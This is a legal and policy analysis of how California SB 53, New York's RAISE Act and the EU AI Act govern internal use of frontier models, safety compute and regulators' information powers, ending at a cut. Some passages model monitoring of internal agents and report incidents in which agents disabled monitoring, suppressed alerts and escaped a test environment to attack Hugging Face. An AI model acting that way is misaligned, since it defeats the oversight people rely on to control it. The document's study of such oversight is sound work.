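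The law requires a transparency report, a short report on each new frontier model, only when the developer deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, not counting outside evaluators. A model that only the developer's staff and agents use therefore needs no transparency report.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The office does not have to approve the schedule, so a developer could report once a year unless someone successfully argued that this was unreasonable.

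The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, and the phrase "any assessment" suggests that a developer with no new assessment has nothing to send. But a developer must follow its own framework, which must explain how it assesses the risk from internal use, so skipping assessments altogether would break the law. How often it assesses the risk depends largely on its framework.

| Document | Required contents | Who receives it |
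|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Standards and best practices; capability thresholds; mitigations; reviews before release or extensive internal use; outside assessors; updates to the framework; security of unreleased weights; incident response; internal governance; risks of internal use | The public |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | Website; contact channel; release date; languages; types of output; intended uses; restrictions on use | The public |
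| Additions to the transparency report (large developers) | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | The public |
| Internal-use summary (large developers) | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report (all frontier developers) | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether it was associated with internal use | Office of Emergency Services |

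None of these documents has to include compute, chip-hours or the number of agents, though a developer could include such figures in its summary.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A developer that moved half of its safety agents to capabilities work would have to mention this only if it had assessed the change as raising the risk of such an incident. The increase in risk would be hard to show, because less safety research usually makes future models riskier in ways that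 nobody can tie to one event.

### New York's version

The RAISE Act requires the same documents, but gives the state more influence over the summaries. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the duty as matching California's, and the default period is also three months. But in the New York State Senate text, a developer must request any other schedule, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to it. The office could refuse a fast-growing developer's request to report only once a year. It could also require figures on how much a developer's agents work as a condition of a slower schedule, though the act doesn't mention such conditions.

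New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In California, the list of reports that officials may pass on includes critical safety incidents and employees' complaints but not internal-use summaries. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, might therefore have to get the summaries another way.

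Both states require officials to review incident reports, but neither requires them to review or respond to the internal-use summaries. New York's original act would have required an independent audit every year, but according to Cooley, the amended act has no audit requirement.

### Redactions and public records

Developers in both states may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a developer included its internal compute in a framework, it could probably redact the figure as a trade secret, since competitors could use it to estimate how much research the company does.

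The internal-use summaries don't need redactions because developers send them confidentially. California exempts them from its Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request documents from state agencies. New York has a similar exemption, but it cites the section on transparency instead of the one that creates the summaries. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a journalist or rival company could challenge the exemption.

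Late amendments to the California bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a good case for keeping parts of these reports confidential. A candid assessment would describe where a company's monitoring is weak, which would help hackers, and a developer that had to publish everything might write less. But these reasons apply much less to a figure such as the total hours that agents worked, which would give hackers little help in defeating the monitoring. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state received useful information. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but the report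 doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries. New York's annual report, due from 2028, can include any information that the office publishing it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could cover general findings about internal use.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to use a fifth of its compute for safety might break this rule, but one that published nothing about its compute would not.

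### What a careful assessment of research agents would include

Neither state requires figures on agents, but a developer could hardly assess the risk from thousands of research agents without them. For example, the invented developer's internal agents use 10^27 FLOP a year, or 2.5 × 10^26 a quarter. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that is enough to process 2.5 × 10^14 tokens. If an agent processes 10 million tokens in an average work session, counting the text it rereads, the agents complete 25 million sessions a quarter.

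Suppose that in one session out of a million, an agent tries to do something dangerous, such as copying itself to an outside server. Suppose also that a monitoring system checks 80% of the sessions and catches 95% of the dangerous attempts in the sessions it checks. The expected number of attempts that the developer misses is:

missed attempts = sessions × rate of attempts × (1 − share checked × share caught)

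This gives 25 million × 0.000001 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 6 missed attempts a quarter. If the developer doubles its use of agents without expanding the monitoring, the system checks only 40% of the sessions, and the number of missed attempts rises to 50 million × 0.000001 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) = 31. The developer misses about five times as many attempts even though the model is no more likely to misbehave in any one session. An assessment that reported only the model's behavior in tests would not show the increase.

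The developer therefore needs to know how many sessions its agents run and how many it checks. If the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as each session it checks, checking 80% of sessions takes 8% as much compute as the agents use. A careful assessment might include this figure, which would be one of the few measures of safety compute in any report to a government.

The assessment should also describe what the agents can do without a person's approval, such as starting large training runs or changing the monitoring system's code, because some agents are riskier than others and monitoring can fail. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported early in October that some of its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An assessor would want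 to know how many agents had this access and for how long.

Even an assessment with all of these numbers would reveal little about allocation, because the formula doesn't depend on what the agents were working on. If the developer moved all of its safety agents to capabilities work, with the same access and monitoring, the result would still be 6. The assessor has a reason to count agents by task only when the task affects the risk. For example, agents that build the monitoring system should be counted separately, because sabotage there could hide other problems.

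The developer could also leave all of this out of its summary. It could truthfully write that it monitors most agent activity and considers the risk low, without giving any numbers.

Producing the numbers shouldn't be difficult. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a survey about their internal use of models. OpenAI answered that a monitoring system reviews all of its standard internal coding agents, including their full conversation histories and reasoning. Another company answered that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use, keeps them for at least 30 days and analyzes all internal interactions for abnormal activity. A company with such logs can count its sessions with almost no extra work, though labeling each session by purpose would take more.

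### Models used only internally in the EU

The EU addresses internal use through the rules on placing a model on the market. Most duties for general-purpose models apply to providers. A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. The Commission's guidelines give examples such as offering the model through an app, a cloud service or a download.

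The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to people in the EU, or that affect people's rights there. This follows Recital 97 of the AI Act, which exempts a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition. An agent that keeps a public chatbot's servers running might be essential to the chatbot. An agent that runs experiments for next year's model probably isn't essential to any current product, though the developer would struggle to sell next year's model without it.

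The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point more generally. A separate exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. These exemptions suit a university lab or a prototype that a few engineers are testing. They are harder to justify for a finished model that thousands of agents use every day to do a company's engineering, but a developer could still argue that all of that work is development.

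Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which could mean that a developer must manage the risks of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP even if it never sells the model. But recitals don't create duties by themselves, and the articles tie most of the duties to providers, who by definition put models on the market. The reading that exempts purely internal models therefore seems stronger for now, though the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

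A developer that plans to sell a model has some duties before release besides the notification about training compute. Companies that sign the Code of Practice's Safety and Security Chapter agree to assess and manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. They also agree to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model with systemic risk before placing it on the market. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

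This question addresses internal use more directly than any in the state laws. The hypothetical developer would have to tell the AI Office that its agents run on the model, write code for its successor and help to evaluate it. But it could answer in words, without stating how much compute the agents use or how they divide their time. The AI Office would also receive no report on a model that the developer did not plan to sell, while California would receive summaries about that model every few months.

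Some companies go further in their own policies. One developer's framework, hosted by the AI testing nonprofit METR (2025), covers systemic risks from models the developer makes available "or use[s]". The framework has a section on internal use risk reports, but the developer decides whether those reports mention compute.

### Filings and enforcement in 2026

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to the company's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. The announcement doesn't mention internal compute or the number of agents. Its proposals for a federal law include published frameworks and model documentation, but not reports on compute.

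Other developers also published or updated frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them, and notes that Google DeepMind's update added internal deployment. It criticizes the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. It also recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, rather than after. The three questions on internal deployment in the institute's survey cover the timing of outside tests, the level of testing and the safeguards, but not how much the companies use their models.

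Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported early in the year that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) hadn't yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website. The office now has an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer on the default schedule would send about four summaries for 2026. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell how many companies have filed them or whether any included figures on agents.

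Developers have published their figures on AI labor, such as OpenAI's count of agent hours, in their own research posts and investor documents. There is no public evidence that any developer has included internal compute or agent use in a report under SB 53.

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by December 2026. The law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

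California's largest case so far concerns internal use. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). News reports on the case don't mention a claim under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

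SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may explain why the state used other laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the definition as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialize, and no one has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring might meet that definition. If OpenAI reported this to the state as a critical safety incident, the report would be confidential.

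On September 16, OpenAI adopted its own framework for disclosing incidents. It promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That is a lower threshold for disclosure than SB 53 sets, but the framework is voluntary and covers only incidents, so OpenAI could follow it without reporting how much work its agents do.

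Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend changes to the law, and a panel of four experts advised them. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16, and its recommendations need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. For the invented developer, that would probably be most of the 10^27 FLOP that its agents use in a year. As CalMatters describes the recommendation, developers would not have to report the compute for safety research separately.

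## Duties to give safety work enough resources

The California panel's recommendation would create a duty to report, which a developer could meet by disclosing any amount, however small. A duty to provide adequate resources requires the developer to give its safety staff enough compute, people and time to do their job, but doesn't require it to disclose how much it gave them.

A developer can meet a duty to report its safety compute without meeting a duty to provide enough of it, or the reverse. A developer that accurately reports using 0.1% of its compute for safety has probably given its safety staff too little. Another might give its safety staff all the compute they can use but publish nothing, which would meet the duty to provide enough, though outsiders couldn't confirm it. Adequacy is also harder to define than reporting, because how much compute is enough depends on the task.

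The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories whose models carry systemic risk to give safety staff enough compute. Neither the state laws nor Biden's order required this.

### Commitment 8 and compute

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Under Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to defining clear responsibilities for systemic risk within the company, "allocating appropriate resources to actors who have been assigned responsibilities", and promoting a healthy risk culture.

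Measure 8.1 lists the responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company complies if it divides these tasks in a specified way, which includes assigning oversight to a board committee, risk management to executives such as the head of research, and monitoring to at least one executive who doesn't run research or product development.

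Measure 8.2 requires the company's management body, meaning its board and top executives, to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models and include staff, money, access to information and "computational resources". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The safety staff must therefore have enough resources for their work, whatever fraction of the company's compute that takes.

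The measure directly requires only that management oversee the allocation of resources. A board that reviewed the safety budget every quarter but approved a tiny one could argue that it had done so, although the broader wording of Commitment 8 would still count against it.

It is also unclear whose compute counts under Measure 8.2. If the invented developer made its head of research responsible for managing systemic risk, it could claim that a responsible person already controlled the 40% of its compute that goes to experiments. A team that studies how to align models several generations ahead may have no assigned responsibility for the risks of current models, so the developer could probably close that team without breaching the measure.

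### Resources for model evaluation teams

Appendix 3.4 is more concrete, but it covers only the teams that test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. These teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. They must also receive:

- access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as training data and earlier test results;
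- time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests;
- "adequate compute budgets", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- adequate staffing and engineering support.

Engineering support matters because software bugs can make a model look less capable than it is. The company must also give independent outside evaluators adequate resources, but it can rely on their word that they have enough staff.

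Time is the only resource with a specific figure. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and test methods. A company that allowed one week would have to justify the shorter period but wouldn't automatically be in breach.

The glossary doesn't define "adequate", but Appendix 3.2 partly clarifies what it means. It requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse the model could. If criminals could plausibly spend 100 million tokens on a hacking task, a testing team whose budget ran out after one million tokens didn't have adequate compute.

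### What signatories must write about resources

Signatories have to describe some of these resources in documents for the AI Office, but none of the documents has to include an amount of compute.

| Document | What it must cover | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company's final approval |
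| Model Report | Access and other resources given to internal evaluation teams and outside evaluators | AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market |
| Internal records | Processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk | AI Office, on request |
| Published summaries of the framework and Model Report | Risk assessment results and mitigations, with no mention of resources | The public, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

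A company can delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The interim report doesn't have to cover resources, so the AI Office might learn about them only after the model is released.

A developer could write in its Model Report that its evaluators worked for 25 business days, had a version of the model without safeguards, and got all the compute they requested. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the evaluators used a thousand chips or fifty thousand. The AI Office could object that the description wasn't detailed enough, because the Code's preamble makes the required level of detail depend on the risk.

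The framework may reveal even less about resources. It must describe at a high level the company's measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. According to the glossary, mitigation includes governance measures such as those in Commitment 8, so the framework should probably describe how the company allocates resources. But METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) interprets this requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which leaves out the one on resources. On that reading, the framework would have to cover Commitment 8 only under a separate requirement to describe how the company allocates responsibility.

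At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is still appropriate and whether the company has followed it. If a safety team hadn't received the compute it needed, an honest assessment would record that. The Code requires the company to give the AI Office the updated framework, but not the assessment.

### The governance clause in the state laws

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how it sets up internal governance practices to ensure it carries out its safety processes. The clause doesn't mention staff, budgets or compute, and it sets no standard for the practices. A developer could comply by naming a safety committee and explaining how often it meets. New York's clause is nearly the same, but it requires a detailed description, which might lead a cautious developer to mention the committee's staff and budget.

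The state frameworks have two advantages over the EU's. The public can read them, and developers are legally required to follow them. Signatories of the Code also commit to implementing their frameworks, but the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission lets them withdraw at any time. If the invented developer promised in its California framework to use 5% of its compute for safety research and then used 3%, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Proving a breach would be much harder if the developer had only promised "appropriate" resources, so the law gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. A developer could also lower its promise later, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

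SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standard for safety resources existed, developers would have to address it in their SB 53 frameworks.

### Attempts to make adequacy measurable

The available guidance mostly restates the duty. The voluntary AI risk management playbook from the US standards agency NIST advises organizations to verify that their risk teams are "resourced to carry out functions", according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). This advice resembles the EU test and doesn't specify an amount either.

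Lawyers and researchers have criticized the Code as vague more generally. The law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final text gave less detail than earlier drafts on what frameworks should contain, leaving "a lack of clarity" (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The firm suggested that the Commission might hope that companies will reach a consensus among themselves. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) concludes that the Code gives companies too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management.

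METR's example framework (METR, 2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, so it doesn't commit any real company. The August 2025 version repeats the Code's four kinds of resources and adds only that they should be proportionate to the level of risk. But its advice on testing AI agents includes a rule that a company could turn into a budget. Evaluators should let an agent keep working on a task until its performance levels off, or until the inference costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task.

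The AI Office could set a clearer standard. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply. The European Commission says the AI Office may clarify the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years. Since February 2, 2026, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office has worked on applying the Code consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026). As of December 2026, none of these efforts appears to have produced a way to measure whether resources are adequate.

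A European technical standard could also set a minimum amount of compute for safety work. Article 55 of the AI Act lets companies rely on the Code only until such a standard is published, according to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Banking offers a precedent for a numerical minimum, since international rules require banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators first had to agree on what counts as capital and how risky each type of asset is, and nobody has done the equivalent for safety compute.

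### Whether 5% or 1% would be adequate

The hypothetical developer uses 5% of its compute, or about 350 million chip-hours a year, for safety research. We can judge whether that is enough by estimating how much compute its safety staff need.

Suppose that the developer tests its model on 1,000 tasks, each of which would take a skilled person eight hours at $100 an hour. Under METR's rule, the most it would spend on one attempt is $800. The team makes ten attempts at each task with a normal version of the model and ten with a version without safeguards. It then repeats everything once because of bugs:

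1,000 tasks × 10 attempts × 2 versions × 2 runs × $800 = $32 million

At $2 per chip-hour, that is 16 million chip-hours. The developer might need two rounds a year, because the Code generally requires an updated Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models. Suppose the developer also pays for monitoring its internal agents out of the safety budget, and the monitoring takes 8% as much compute as the agents use, as in the previous section.

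| Need | Chip-hours a year | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of evaluations | 32 million | 0.5% |
| Monitoring internal agents | 56 million | 0.8% |
| Total | 88 million | 1.3% |

On these assumptions, 1% would be inadequate, because it would provide 69 million chip-hours and the developer would have to cut either testing or monitoring. With 5%, the developer could do both and have about 260 million chip-hours left for research on making future models safer. It is much harder to judge whether that would be enough, because nobody knows how much research the problem requires.

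Whether 1% is enough depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developer found an equally effective monitor that used half the compute, the total would fall to about 0.9%, and 1% would be enough.

A percentage that is adequate for one developer can also be inadequate for another. If a company with a tenth of the invented developer's compute built an equally dangerous model, it would need the same evaluations, which would take 4.6% of its compute. Monitoring would take another 0.8%, for a total of 5.4%, so a 5% safety share would be too small. This is a good reason for the Code to tie resources to risk instead of setting a fixed percentage.

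Annual totals can also hide shortages. To finish one round of evaluations in 20 business days, or four weeks, the team would need about 24,000 chips running around the clock. That is 3% of the developer's chips, although the round takes only 0.2% of its compute for the year. If another model's final training run had priority during those weeks, the team could be unable to finish its tests even with a generous annual budget.

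### Who would judge

The company's board is the first to judge whether safety work has enough resources, with advice from the executives who monitor systemic risk. They can see the chip-hours and safety teams' requests, but they also have a commercial interest in using the compute for other things.

The Code lets a company have its outside evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office. An evaluator could report, for example, that it had three days and a small compute budget, but it wouldn't know what the internal teams had received. The company must also include any available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

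The AI Office can compare companies because it receives Model Reports from all the signatories with systemic-risk models. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have such models, few enough to examine one by one. But in July 2025 they thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people, and they warned that its staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines.

Comparing companies' safety resources also has a weakness. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, so if every company gave its safety teams too little, the AI Office might come to treat that level as normal. The definition of "appropriate" should prevent this, because it depends on whether the resources are suitable and necessary for the purpose, even if all competitors spend the same.

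It may be easiest to judge whether safety resources were adequate after something goes wrong. If agents disabled a developer's monitoring and its records showed that management had refused the monitoring team's requests for more chips, the company would struggle to defend its allocation, whatever share of its compute went to safety. Signatories must keep track of key decisions on systemic risk, so they should have a record of such a refusal. California's attorney general would have a weaker case, because SB 53 doesn't require the resources to be adequate. The state would have to show that the developer had broken a promise in its own framework or made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

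## Regulators' powers to demand information and inspect

No authority in the EU or the United States automatically receives records showing that a developer's management refused its monitoring team more chips. Several can demand such records, but each needs a legal ground. The European Commission can ask about compliance with the AI Act, and New York's AI office can set the contents of a registration form. In California and at the federal level, the strongest powers belong to authorities with no special mandate for AI, such as the state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

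### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to use the following powers against providers of general-purpose AI models.

| Article | Power or right | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information | The additional information must be necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act |
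| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance measures or risk mitigations; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| 94 | Providers' procedural rights, such as a chance to respond before a decision | Exceptions exist for urgent cases |
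| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can impose the fine on a developer that ignores a request under Article 91, answers it misleadingly, or breaks the underlying duties. If the invented developer had $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, more than the $700 million it spends on compute for safety research in a year. It would rarely make sense for a large company to pay the fine to keep a compute figure secret.

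These articles don't let officials search offices or data centers, although the Commission can do so in competition cases. An evaluation under Article 92 could show how good the model is at hacking, and the source code could show how the developer set up the training, but neither would show how many chip-hours the safety team used. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German outlet Heise, the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself. It would then rely less on developers' test results but would still depend on developers for compute records.

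The Act leaves some procedures to implementing acts, which are binding rules on how to apply an EU law. They cover how the Commission runs evaluations and chooses outside experts under Article 92, and the safeguards for companies in fining proceedings under Article 101. Implementing acts cannot extend the Commission's powers, so its right to ask about compute depends on Article 91 itself.

On September 11, 2026, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is poorly suited to getting information about budgets, so if a developer refused to disclose how much compute it uses for safety, the Commission would more likely fine it.

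### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29, a Saturday. August 24 is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was already reporting the requests that week.

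OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organizations. The AI Office had already reviewed documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. Reviewing voluntary disclosures first is sensible for a regulator that may later have to prove a request was necessary.

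It is less clear how binding the letters were. Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Mondaq distinguishes a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a request by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. The title may mean only that the Commission would adopt a formal decision before fining a company for not answering.

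Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Asking how a developer allocates compute internally would raise a similar problem, because much of that compute goes to models and experiments that the developer never puts on the market.

### The argument that Article 91 covers safety compute

The case for a right to ask about safety compute has five premises:

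1. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks.
2. Signatories of the Code of Practice use it to show that they meet this duty, and in it they promise appropriate resources, including compute, for safety staff.
3. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance with the Act, including adherence to approved codes.
4. Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance.
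5. Nobody can judge whether safety staff had enough compute without knowing how much they had.

If all five hold, the Commission may ask for the figures. The first, third and fourth come almost directly from the Act's text. The second and fifth are open to challenge.

A signatory could object that the Code is voluntary and Article 91 concerns compliance with the Act, so a company that gave its safety staff too little compute might have broken a promise without breaking the law. But a company that doesn't keep its promises under the Code can't rely on it as evidence that it meets Article 55. The AI Office would then have to check by other means, which would give it more reason to request information. Meta, which didn't sign, has the same duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU. The Commission warns in its guidelines that providers outside the Code may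 receive more requests for information.

The fifth premise is the crucial one. A test that finds nothing dangerous may mean that the model is safe or that the testers stopped too early. This weakens the argument a developer could make that the AI Office should judge the tests by their quality, and that a figure in chip-hours adds nothing if the tests were good. In the earlier example, one thorough round of evaluations took 16 million chip-hours. If the invented developer reported using 2 million, the AI Office would have good reason to ask how many attempts the testers had skipped or cut short. The figure wouldn't prove a breach, since another team might have methods that use less compute, but it would help the office decide what to examine next.

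EU courts have long reviewed a similar power in competition law. The Court of Justice asks whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it requested information, that the answer would help it determine whether a company had broken the rules. In HeidelbergCement (2016), the court annulled a request because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. Under the Orkem judgment (1989), the Commission can demand facts but cannot force a company to admit an infringement. If the courts applied the same principles to the AI Act, the AI Office could ask a company how many chip-hours the evaluators used, but not whether it had given them too few.

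### Limits on the question

The closer a question is to a specific duty, the easier it would be to defend. The invented developer might receive questions such as these:

| Question | Link to a duty | Would it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| How many chip-hours did the teams testing the released model use? | Direct, since Article 55 requires evaluations | Very likely |
| Which of their requests for compute did management refuse? | Direct | Very likely |
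| How much compute monitors the agents that run on the released model? | Fairly direct, if the monitoring reduces a systemic risk | Probably |
| What share of all compute goes to safety? | Indirect, because adequacy depends on the task | Uncertain |
| How much compute goes to research on aligning future models? | Weak, because no model on the market is involved | Probably not |

The uncertain case for requesting a full breakdown of a developer's compute could become stronger during an investigation. If the developer defended a small testing budget by claiming that it had no more chips to spare, the AI Office would need to know its total compute, and how much went to other purposes, to check that claim. Without such a defense or a suspected shortage, a request for the full breakdown would look more like research than enforcement.

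Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but doesn't let a company withhold them from the Commission. It also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, so the Commission has to justify a request more carefully when the figure is more sensitive. The Commission could limit how much sensitive detail a company has to disclose by accepting a range, such as "between 1% and 3% of chip-hours", when it doesn't need an exact number.

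Article 91 also applies only to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". According to the European Commission, it does not apply to models used only for research and development before release. Some recent releases may still fall within the grace period, which lasts until August 2027.

The AI Office would keep what it learned confidential, except for what the Commission could publish without revealing business secrets. Regulators could therefore use Article 91 to learn about one company's safety compute, but the public wouldn't get a figure for comparing companies.

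### New York's disclosure statement

New York's RAISE Act doesn't give its AI office a power like the one in Article 91. The New York State Senate text contains no clause on subpoenas or inspections. But the office decides what goes into the disclosure statement, a registration document that large frontier developers must file.

Under section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, the disclosure statement "shall contain all the information required by the office" (subdivision 2). It must identify the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people (subdivision 3).

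On a broad reading, subdivision 3 sets a minimum that the office can add to. It refers to information required by the office, and the legislature could have referred to information required by the section if it had wanted only the four items. On this reading, the office could also ask for total compute and the share used for safety.

On a narrow reading, the office can ask only for information of the same kind as the items on the list. Those items all help officials identify and contact a developer, so the general phrase might cover a tax number or the name of a subsidiary, but not how a company uses its chips. New York courts are also wary of agencies that make policy the legislature didn't choose. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had adopted after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on any.

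The narrow reading seems safer for a requirement as large as a compute breakdown. The broad reading would be easier to defend for a single figure that helps the office apply the law, such as the training compute of the developer's largest model, which determines whether the law covers the company.

A compute figure in the disclosure statement would have some consequences the office might not want. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A developer might therefore have to file again if its safety share fell from 5% to 2%, which would be useful to the office, but also if its total compute doubled, which happens often. The figures might also be less confidential than the summaries of internal-use risks, which the act exempts from public records requests. The act has no such exemption for disclosure statements, so a developer would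 have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The fine of $1,000 a day also applies to a false statement that the developer doesn't correct. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the act as also letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a missing statement, and up to $3 million for later violations. The invented developer's chips cost about $1.6 million an hour to run, so $1 million would pay for about 38 minutes of compute. The ban on operating without a statement would matter more than the fines if the state were willing to enforce it in court.

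### Rules that New York could adopt

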